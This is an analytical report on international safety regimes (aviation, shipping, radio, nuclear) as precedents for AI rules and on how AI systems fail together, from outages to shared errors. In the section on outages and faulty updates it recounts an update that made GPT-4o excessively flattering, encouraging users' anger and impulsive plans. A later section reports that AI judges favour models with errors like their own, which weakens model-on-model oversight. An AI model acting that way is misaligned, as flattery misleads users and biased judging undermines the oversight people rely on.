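If both choose A, State 2 gets 2 and would have preferred B. But it would get 0 if it switched to B alone, so it stays with A. If both chose B, State 1 would stay with B for the same reason. The states may argue for years about which rule to adopt, but once they adopt one, neither has a reason to cheat. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) starts from this game, which economists call the Battle of the Sexes, to explain how countries agree on product standards.

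Mismatched standards can be expensive even when the parties are not adversaries. In 1999 NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter because a contractor that worked in English units forgot to convert one set of figures to metric.

Now suppose that each state decides whether to hold its shipowners to a costly safety rule or let them cut corners.

| Cooperation | State 2 is safe | State 2 cuts corners |
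|---|---|---|
| **State 1 is safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State 1 cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State 2 is safe, State 1 gets 3 by being safe and 4 by cutting corners. If State 2 cuts corners, State 1 gets 1 by being safe and 2 by cutting corners. State 1 therefore does better by cutting corners whatever State 2 does, and the same is true for State 2. Both end up with 2, although both could have had 3 by being safe.

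A market access condition can change this result. Suppose foreign ports turn away unsafe ships, so that a state loses 2 points whenever it cuts corners. If State 2 is safe, State 1 gets 3 by being safe and 2 (4 − 2) by cutting corners. If State 2 cuts corners, State 1 gets 1 by being safe and 0 (2 − 2) by cutting corners too. Safety is then the better choice whatever the other state does.

Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if it were certain, but inspectors miss some offenders. If they catch a fraction *q* of them, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 2 × *q*, which is above 1 only when they catch more than half. With a penalty of 4, they would need to catch more than a quarter. This helps explain why shipowners obeyed MARPOL's equipment rules much more often than its limits on discharges.

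The number of states also matters. Mattli and Büthe cite Snidal's finding that extra participants do not impede coordination "to nearly the same extent" as they impede cooperation. A common radio system becomes more attractive as more users join, but each new state that promises to enforce a safety rule is one more for the others to watch.

Accidents and interoperability are therefore separate rationales for international rules, although a single disaster can involve both. Büthe and Mattli's *Standards for global markets* recounts that when fire destroyed much of Baltimore early in the twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York but could not connect their hoses to the city's hydrants. No city gained from the mismatch, and a common connector would have solved it. A common connector would not have helped if the cities had instead hired fewer firefighters and relied on one another's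 crews.

Governments' rules can also impose costs abroad, which Abbott and Snidal distinguish from physical effects such as smoke. US and European regulators, for instance, use different crash-test dummies, so carmakers have to test their cars twice. Governments sometimes create such costs on purpose. In 1986, at the request of Japan's new ski manufacturers, a Japanese product-safety association adopted a design standard that no foreign ski met. Its stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. Countries can thus use safety rules against commercial rivals, so agreement is not necessarily easy even when no military rivals are involved.

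### Power and the choice of rule

In the coordination table, neither state can improve on a shared rule without making the other worse off. Economists call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. Krasner argues that states negotiating about global communications have mostly disagreed over which point on this frontier to choose, and that their relative power explains the result. A state with a large market or most of the equipment can adopt rule A and wait. The other state must then choose between a rule it likes less and no connection.

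Power also affected whether states made rules at all. Krasner found that they created regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could get what it wanted alone, but not for radio broadcasting or observing other countries by satellite. In both of the latter, power was lopsided and governments disagreed about basic principles. The United States defended the free flow of information, for example, while the Soviet Union claimed a right to keep out foreign propaganda and jammed Western stations for decades. A country with good satellites could photograph its neighbours without their consent, so it had little to gain from negotiating.

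States made one attempt at a broadcasting treaty, a 1936 League of Nations convention in which they promised to stop broadcasts that incited people in other countries to revolt or war. Germany, Italy and Japan, the governments most likely to break such a promise, did not join.

These cases support part of the historical claim and suggest a way to improve it. Frequency allocation and propaganda both involved radio, but states could agree on rules only for frequency allocation. The use in dispute therefore predicted agreement better than the technology did. However, Krasner's evidence is a handful of cases from one field, and he knew the outcomes when he judged the balance of power in each. His theory is probably more reliable as an explanation of these cases than as a forecast for AI.

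Mattli and Büthe doubt that power alone determines outcomes. They argue that firms do best when their national standard-setting system fits well with the international one, and that this fit is largely a historical accident. In their survey of 2001 and 2002, large majorities of firms in both the United States and Europe expected more standards to be international. Most European respondents welcomed this, but Americans were almost evenly split. The United States was by far the strongest country at the time, so national power alone does not easily explain why so many of its firms were unenthusiastic.

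### From accidents to hostile acts

Weapons treaties are the clearest counterexamples to the historical claim. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all states without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them, and international inspectors check these states' nuclear material. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons, and by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared.

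The regimes for aircraft and ships have also expanded to cover deliberate harm. In 1974, after a wave of hijackings, ICAO's Council adopted a security annex through the same procedure it uses for runway markings. The annex requires each state to run a national security programme and to keep weapons and explosives off aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO began auditing states' security measures. From November 2003, it required large airliners to have cockpit doors that could resist gunfire.

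A rule meant to stop one kind of attacker can help another. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The reinforced door, designed to stop attackers in the cabin, worked as intended and kept the captain from getting back in.

Even governments openly hostile to each other cooperated against hijackers. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, which had no diplomatic relations, each agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. They could agree because each was worried about hijackers landing on its own territory. Cuba cancelled the agreement in 1976 because Fidel Castro blamed the CIA for a bomb that had destroyed a Cuban airliner.

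Shipping followed a similar course after 2001. Governments met at IMO in December 2002 and added a security chapter to SOLAS, along with a detailed code for ships and ports. Each ship covered by the code needs a security plan, a security officer and a silent alarm that alerts the authorities on shore, and ports need their own plans. The rules took effect in July 2004, only 19 months later, because governments could use tacit acceptance and the existing system of port inspections. A port may refuse entry to a ship that does not comply, so the market penalty that enforces lifeboat rules also enforces security plans.

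Most governments regard hijackers and terrorists as common adversaries. Aviation security rules therefore create much the same incentives as safety rules, because every state gains if all airports screen passengers properly, but each can save money by screening them badly. This makes it harder to draw conclusions from security rules about rivalry between states.

Satellite-navigation jamming is a better test, because the suspected culprits are usually governments. Signals from these distant satellites are so weak at ground level that a fairly modest transmitter can drown them out. In spring 2024, interference forced two Finnair aircraft to turn back from Tartu in Estonia, where the airport's approach procedures then depended on satellite navigation. Finnair suspended its flights there for about a month.

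The radio rules apply to such jamming because ITU's constitution defines harmful interference to include anything that "endangers the functioning of a radionavigation service". In March 2025 the heads of ICAO, IMO and ITU jointly urged states to protect satellite navigation and to keep enough older navigation equipment as a backup. The advice about backups was sensible, but it suggests that the agencies did not expect the jamming to stop soon. States have a binding rule but lack an effective way to penalise a government that breaks it for military reasons.

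### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". Governments wrote that article in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner.

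In May 2025, the Council voted that Russia had breached its obligations. ICAO announced that this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. Australia and the Netherlands asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation, with a timetable, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025).

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. It mainly argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply to states' actions in an armed conflict, and that the Council had no authority to hear the case. It relies on Article 89, under which the treaty "shall not affect the freedom of action" of the states affected by a war. Its fallback arguments challenge the Council's handling of the evidence and its finding that Russia was responsible, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

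The Council had interpreted the war clause more narrowly. It reasoned that a state does not violate Article 3 *bis* if it uses force in line with the UN Charter or conducts military operations under the laws of war. This implies that an unlawful attack on an airliner can still be a violation in wartime.

Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, proposes as a further limit that a state that starts a war of aggression should not be able to invoke Article 89, because it would benefit from its own wrongdoing. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion of February 2022 as aggression, but no authoritative body has reached the same finding about the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

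The ruling has had little practical effect. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends such a decision until the International Court of Justice decides the appeal. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that Russia's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that the decision was frozen and that the court had begun to consider the merits. The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reports that Russia also refuses to extradite two of its citizens whom a Dutch court sentenced to life in prison over the attack.

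ICAO's members used a civil aviation treaty to judge a military act, but they did so almost eleven years later, and no remedy has followed so far. The judges could settle whether Article 89 exempts military action in wartime from the treaty, although they may decide the case on Russia's other arguments.

Russia and Ukraine have both continued to use ICAO. In September 2026 Ukraine asked it to support a complete ban on civilian flights over Russia, citing the growing number of Ukrainian drones there. Russia asked it to condemn Ukraine's warnings to pilots, according to Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации*. Appealing to ICAO demands very little of a government, so these requests are only weak evidence that either country feels bound by its rules. But they show that two states can remain members of the same safety regime while at war with each other.

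### The conventions after Chernobyl

Nuclear power is a useful case because it combines accidents, military rivalry and harm across borders. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was a Soviet design derived from reactors for making weapons plutonium. Fallout soon crossed into other countries, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation.

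Five months later, governments meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, and both the United States and the Soviet Union signed them. One requires a state to notify others promptly of an accident that could have serious radiological effects beyond its borders, including when and where it happened. The other sets out how states can request and provide emergency help. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months after the explosion.

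This is hard to reconcile with the idea that rivals make binding accident rules only for harmless technologies. The notification duty covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which is broad enough to include reactors on warships. Notification is optional for accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises declared that they would do it voluntarily.

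States were more cautious about rules for operating reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, applies only to civil nuclear power stations on land. It contains general duties, such as having an independent regulator, and relies on members to review one another's reports. The strictest duty therefore concerns what a government must do after an accident, when disclosure reveals relatively little about its military capabilities, far less than letting foreigners dictate the design of its naval reactors would.

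### The military exemptions

The authors of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* did not think of aviation as harmless. They were writing in 1944, in the middle of a bombing war, and their preamble warns that the abuse of civil aviation "can become a threat to the general security". They dealt with the danger largely by leaving military aircraft out of the treaty. The rules for ships and radio contain similar exemptions:

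| Rules | Exemption | Remaining duty |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention, Article 3 | Military, customs and police aircraft | States must have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when regulating their own state aircraft |
| SOLAS, chapter I | Warships and troopships | None under that chapter's general exemption |
| MARPOL, Article 3 | Warships, naval auxiliaries and other state ships on non-commercial service | States must make these ships act consistently with the treaty where this is reasonable and practicable |
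| ITU constitution, Article 48 | Military radio installations | Installations must avoid harmful interference "so far as possible" |

Such an exemption can be open to abuse. If a government invokes Article 48 for a satellite, other countries have difficulty checking whether the satellite is really military, or even in use. In 2022 ITU's members tried to limit such abuse. Under ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023), a government must state openly that it is invoking Article 48, may do so only for military installations, and must give up the exemption if the use changes. ITU's Bureau can ask for an explanation, and the Radio Regulations Board can decide that the ordinary rules apply.

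The government still does not have to reveal anything that might harm its defences. If it appeals, the Board's decision has no effect until the next world radio conference, which could be three or four years away. The members evidently wanted to stop companies' satellites from passing as military ones, but did not want foreign officials to examine the real military satellites.

One interpretation of the exemptions is that they made agreement possible, because states could accept inspections of merchant ships if their warships were exempt. The chronology fits this well, since the first general radio treaty, the Berlin convention of 1906, already left naval and military stations "entire" freedom, subject to duties to avoid disturbing other stations and to give priority to distress calls. The Cold War did not keep the two superpowers out of these regimes either. Both belonged to ITU and IMO,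 and the Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970.

The other interpretation is that the exemptions make the precedent irrelevant to rivalry. States never had to give up a military advantage for safety, so their willingness to regulate airliners is no evidence that they would accept limits on technology they might use against each other. Russia's reliance on Article 89 and the continued jamming of satellite navigation support this view, since governments at war usually set aside safety rules that conflicted with their aims.

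The sceptical interpretation goes too far, because some accident rules do bind armed forces. The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to every vessel on the high seas, including warships, since a merchant ship has to know which way an approaching destroyer will turn. In May of that year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after their warships had harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. Each government agreed to make its captains follow the collision rules strictly, and both banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. The agreement made an accidental war less likely without requiring either navy to give up weapons.

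The Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids the military use of chemical weapons, also shows that a military exemption is not always necessary. But most armed forces had come to see chemical weapons as having limited value, and they were not ready to give up aircraft, ships or radio. For technologies that armed forces intended to keep using, the exemptions probably did make broad agreement easier. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no comparable regime in which states tried to include their armed forces from the start.

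### The claim that survives

Governments can make binding rules even when they are rivals and even when a technology has military uses. But the weapons treaties differ from the aviation precedent. They limit what states may possess or do with a weapon, and they often depend on governments admitting inspectors to sensitive sites. The rules for airliners and merchant ships mostly govern products that companies already want to sell or operate abroad, which gives other governments an easy way to penalise poor safety.

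The history best supports the claim that rival states can agree on detailed technical rules, and keep updating them for decades, when the rules apply mainly to civilian use, leave armed forces largely free and can be broken for little strategic gain. A market penalty is unlikely to stop a state that can gain a military advantage by breaking a rule. The precedent can therefore support binding rules for civilian AI even among rivals, provided that governments can separate civilian from military AI well enough to exempt the latter.

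## How likely are AI systems to fail together?

AI services with hundreds of millions of users have already failed or misbehaved everywhere at once, and researchers have found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes in tests. The documented harm has been small so far, mostly interrupted work and poor advice. The chance of something worse depends on what causes the systems to fail together, because a precaution against one kind of joint failure may be useless against another.

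### Four routes to joint failure

| Route | Invented example | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service goes down | Travel agencies in ten countries lose the model behind their booking assistants | A contract with a second supplier |
| A shared update introduces a fault | A new version of a medical model misreads doses in every hospital that uses it | Releasing the update to a few hospitals first |
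| Separately built models make the same mistake | Models from three companies all miss the same rare tumour | Human checks, or a different method |
| Systems react to one another | Trading programs sell because other programs are selling | Automatic pauses in trading |

A hospital with two suppliers can keep working if one has an outage, but the second supplier won't help if both models miss the same tumour. Shared mistakes are also harder to notice than outages. Users know within minutes that a service is down, but several models that give the same wrong answer seem to confirm one another, as Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out.

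AI products with different names may have parts in common. Many companies build on the same few models, and the developers of those models train them on much of the same text. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) hypothesized that the more components systems share, the more alike their results for any one person will be.

### Why averages hide joint failures

Suppose that *n* systems each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and that *r* is the correlation between any two of them. If *r* is 0, one failure tells you nothing about the other system. If *r* is 1, both fail or neither does. The average number of failures is *n* × *p* whatever the value of *r*, but the variance, which measures how much the number changes from day to day, is:

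*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Each system contributes *p* × (1 − *p*) to this total, and its link with each of the other *n* − 1 systems adds *r* times as much again. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, roughly the distance between a typical day and the average. For 10,000 systems that each fail on 1 per cent of days, the formula gives:

| Correlation (*r*) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
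|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

If failures are uncorrelated, almost every day brings between 70 and 130 of them, which a repair team can plan for. A correlation of 0.1 leaves the average unchanged, but many days have few failures and a few days have very many.

Even the correlation does not determine how bad the worst day is. In one pattern that fits the third row, about 1,100 systems fail together every eleventh day and none fail in between. In another, about 90 systems fail on an ordinary day, and all 10,000 fail once in 1,000 days. An inspector who followed the systems in the second pattern for a year or two would probably record a steady failure rate of 0.9 per cent and see no sign that they could all fail at once.

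The formula also shows that having many similar systems gives little protection. Dividing *n* by the part in square brackets gives the number of independent systems whose failure rate would vary as much. For 10,000 systems with a correlation of 0.1, that number is about ten. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty of their estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and at that correlation, adding more models would never raise the number above 1.7.

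### Outages and faulty updates

The clearest recent example of a faulty shared update involved security software rather than an AI model. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers around the world. One rule made the company's program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had failed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Microsoft estimated that the crash affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, so a shared fault can cause trouble in many countries even when the product has a small market share, if many people depend on its customers' work.

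OpenAI had a milder case on 25 April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged some users' anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's measurements before the release had looked good, although a few testers felt that something was slightly off. The company began restoring the previous version three days after the release.

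In August and September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that ran Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some of the models' answers, and the company took weeks to find them. One bug sent requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8 per cent of one model's requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change. Different users noticed different symptoms, which made it hard for engineers to see a pattern.

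Complete outages were easier to spot. On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT worked badly for much of the day. On 18 November an oversized file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude. Someone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could lose both to the same fault, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors with separate models.

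Driverless taxis provided a physical example that December, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. This was a sensible precaution for one car, but so many asked at once that the staff fell behind, and some of the cars stopped in the road and held up traffic.

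None of these AI failures came close to the CrowdStrike crash in cost, let alone to an airliner accident. One reason is that a company that runs a model on its own servers can restore an earlier version for everyone at once, whereas someone had to fix many of the crashed Windows machines in person. A developer cannot do this for copies that people download and run themselves. The record is probably incomplete, since most of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves. Subtle faults like Anthropic's are the most likely to be missing.

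### Programs written separately

Developing systems separately is an obvious defence against shared faults. Engineers have long proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority answer. Aircraft designers use a similar idea when they fit a backup computer that differs from the main one. The method works best if the versions fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

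Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The experimenters then ran each program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

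If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed together, so a common teacher was not the explanation. Several students had made the same geometry mistakes. For instance, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

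Separate development still helped a great deal. By the paper's counts, an average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while an average pair failed on the same case about 13 times. If failures had been independent, such a pair would have failed together only about once in three million cases, so the actual rate was about 36 times higher. Yet the correlation between failures was only about 0.02. The chance that two similar systems both fail is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is each system's chance of failing and *r* is the correlation. When *p* is tiny, the second term dominates even if *r* is small, so a correlation that looks negligible can account for nearly all of the joint failures.

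Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Later work mostly supported the main finding. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in programmers' working conditions would not remove many of the shared faults. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a partial replication by Hatton did not find independence either. The most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for almost everyone.

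### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

AI developers use similar methods and much of the same training text, so they have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. The most quoted measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 350 models. It reported that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

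That figure applies to 71 of the models, which answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for a Stanford leaderboard called HELM. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33 per cent of the time. The other 349 models, which answered 12,032 questions for a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, agreed 42 per cent of the time. Most of those questions had ten options, so chance agreement would be only 13 per cent. The 42 per cent is therefore further above chance than the 60 per cent. Gradient Institute mistakenly applies the 60 per cent figure to all 350 models.

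Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent is how often two models' answers matched on questions both got wrong. It is not a value for *r* in the variance formula, which depends on how often models are wrong on the same question. Wrong answers can also match because of the question itself. If one wrong option is especially tempting, two people who have never met may both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are.

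Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design, and that accurate models shared more errors even without either in common. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and shared errors with a different measure. They measured how much two models agreed beyond what chance would produce given each model's accuracy, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

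Better models also make fewer mistakes, but that does not necessarily solve the problem for people who use one model to check another. If two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, independently of each other, both are wrong on 4 per cent. If each is wrong on only 5 per cent, but always on the same questions, both are wrong on 5 per cent. The models in the second pair are far more accurate, but neither can correct the other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy.

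More recent studies have measured correlations between errors directly, and their results vary a lot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts of real events. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI answers, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks.

| Task | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
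|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| Forecasting | Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |
| Judging AI answers | Leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| Judging AI answers | A leading model and a freely downloadable one | 0.07 |
| The 62 tasks | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, so the three AI forecasters' errors were much more alike than people's are. But Claude's and Gemini's errors were closely correlated in forecasting and nearly uncorrelated on the 62 tasks, where several other models formed a cluster with a correlation of 0.90. The studies may have used different versions of the models, but the task evidently matters too, so no single correlation describes AI systems in general.

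In the judging study, six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Adding weaker judges brought in more independent evidence, but meant relying partly on less accurate models. Polling several models can also give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98 per cent of the questions, but the majority often agreed on a wrong one.

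### Commercial services

Leaderboards include many models that few people use, but Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined services that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies sold. Three services recognised spoken commands, three judged the emotion in a face and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. Earlier researchers had tested them on eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022.

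On all eleven sets, the three competing services failed on the same items more often than they would by chance. In one set of spoken digits, they got 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the recordings wrong. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 per cent of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they all failed on 12.9 per cent.

Competition did little to correct errors that all three services shared. When a service improved, these made up only 10 per cent of the errors it corrected, although they were 27 per cent of those it could have corrected. In one year, Amazon's text service corrected its errors on 303 Chinese reviews, all of which a rival already had right.

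The researchers deliberately did not adjust for difficulty, although some recordings are unclear. They argued that difficulty depends on who is doing the task, and that people could easily label many of the items on which all the services failed. But when they compared AI models with dermatologists on images of skin disease, the doctors' results were even more alike than the models'. Replacing people with AI does not always make results more correlated, because people with the same training also share mistakes.

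### From shared mistakes to shared accidents

Almost all of these studies measure whether models fail on the same question, whereas a joint accident usually requires them to fail at the same time. If every medical model overlooked the same rare drug interaction, the mistake could harm patients in dozens of countries, but one at a time over several years, as people taking that combination of drugs happened to ask. The harm would be serious, and one correction might prevent most of it, but it would not overwhelm hospitals on a single day.

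For AI systems to fail together, some event has to present many of them with the same difficulty at once. The power cut in San Francisco did this to Waymo's cars. A new disease, a sudden change in prices or an unusual storm could do it to systems in many countries. Researchers learn little about such events from test questions, because they choose the questions in advance and the models answer them separately.

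For a shared mistake to cause a large accident, people must also act on it without catching it, and its effects must add up. If a thousand forecasts of electricity demand made the same error, a whole region could run short of power, whereas different errors would partly cancel out. In film recommendations, identical errors do no more damage than different ones. The measured correlations are therefore good evidence that a second AI model is a weak safeguard, but poor evidence about how often large accidents will occur.

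### Hiring with a shared algorithm

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring real harm because it uses records of decisions about actual applicants. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Most of the employers were large, with offices in North America, Europe, Asia and elsewhere. Applicants played online games that tested traits like attention and willingness to take risks, and pymetrics trained its models to pick out people who played like employees already in the role. It had only 555 models for 1,746 jobs, so most jobs shared a model with others. The models rejected 42 per cent of applications on average, and a person probably never looked at most of those.

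Of the people who applied for four jobs, the algorithms rejected 10 per cent from all four. If each job had independently rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, the algorithms rejected 4 per cent from all ten, compared with about 0.02 per cent by the same calculation. The second comparison is more striking, but it is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected every time, while more than 35,000 people applied for four jobs.

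Repeated rejections arose partly because applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days, so one bad session could count against them at every employer. But independent employers would also tend to reject weaker candidates repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability. They compared their data with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, and found no excess of repeated rejections there. However, the economists had made the invented applicants about equally appealing, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a shared algorithm from real differences between people.

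The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. To have less than one chance in 1,000 of being rejected by every model they tried, applicants would have needed to try about 25, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

A shared algorithm can also make hiring worse for employers, even if the algorithm is better than their own judgement. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple market in which two firms each hire one person. The following example uses invented numbers but works in a similar way.

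Suppose there is one outstanding candidate. A firm's own interviewers recognise her 70 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 85 per cent of the time. The firms choose in random order. If both rely on their own interviewers, they overlook her only when both sets of interviewers do, so one of them hires her 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If both use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking and make the same mistake, so their joint chance is only 85 per cent. Each firm's own chance of hiring her, in per cent, is:

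| | Firm 2 interviews | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 interviews** | 45.5, 45.5 | 40, 55 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 55, 40 | 42.5, 42.5 |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and end up with 42.5 per cent each, when they could have had 45.5. This is a cooperation problem like the one over ship safety, except that the firms are competing for accuracy and neither is cutting corners. It also arises without any outage or bug.

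Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such cases exist, but not that they are common or very harmful. In the example, an algorithm that was right more than 91 per cent of the time would have been better for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the applicants who found jobs were happier with their employers when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose between them.

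### When systems react to one another

A financial market can crash even when every system in it works as its makers intended. Suppose 100 funds hold shares in the same company, and each fund's sale lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. If all of them use a model that sells after a 5 per cent fall, such a fall makes all 100 sell, and the price drops by roughly another 10 per cent. If their selling points are instead spread evenly between 5 and 25 per cent, each further percentage point of decline makes only five funds sell. Their sales lower the price by half a point, which triggers fewer sales, and the decline soon fades.

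Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) wrote *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system. They warn that banks and investors using similar models may take similar risks and respond to news in the same way. Dependence on a few AI suppliers could add a single point of failure, and fast automated trading leaves people less time to intervene. They also expect users to abandon a trusted model abruptly after discovering a flaw, which might lead many investors to try to sell the same assets at once.

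People in finance thought alike before AI. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that risk managers learn the same theories from the same textbooks, and that four companies already supply more than half of the market for risk-management software. Their report explains in detail how AI could make this worse, but does not estimate how likely a crisis is or how much AI would add to the losses.

The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010 gives some idea of how quickly automated systems can fail together. Share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. US regulators traced the fall to a large automated sale of share-index contracts in a nervous market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, while other buyers withdrew. The contracts stopped falling after a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in them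 for five seconds.

Cecchetti and colleagues judge that crashes of this kind have done limited damage so far, because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered. They recommend strengthening the automatic pauses, since AI could spread such rapid reactions beyond specialist traders. A pause works well on an exchange, where one operator can stop all trading in a contract. A pause would be much harder to arrange among AI agents that deal with one another across many companies and countries, because nobody can stop them all.

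## Which international rules already cover self-driving cars, ships and aircraft?

Driverless cars and autonomous cargo ships got their first worldwide rules in 2026. By early December these rules had created few legal duties, because the strongest part of the car rules was not yet in force and the ship rules were voluntary. Aircraft had no worldwide rules specifically for AI, although any AI on board had to meet the ordinary requirements for aircraft.

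### One set of car rules under two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted safety requirements for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. The requirements do not cover systems that only assist a driver. Manufacturers had feared that a vehicle developed for one market might be blocked from others, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Governments thus had both safety and trade motives, much as they did in aviation.

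Governments adopted identical requirements for self-driving cars in two votes because there are two vehicle treaties with different members. They approved UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement and established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under a 1998 agreement.

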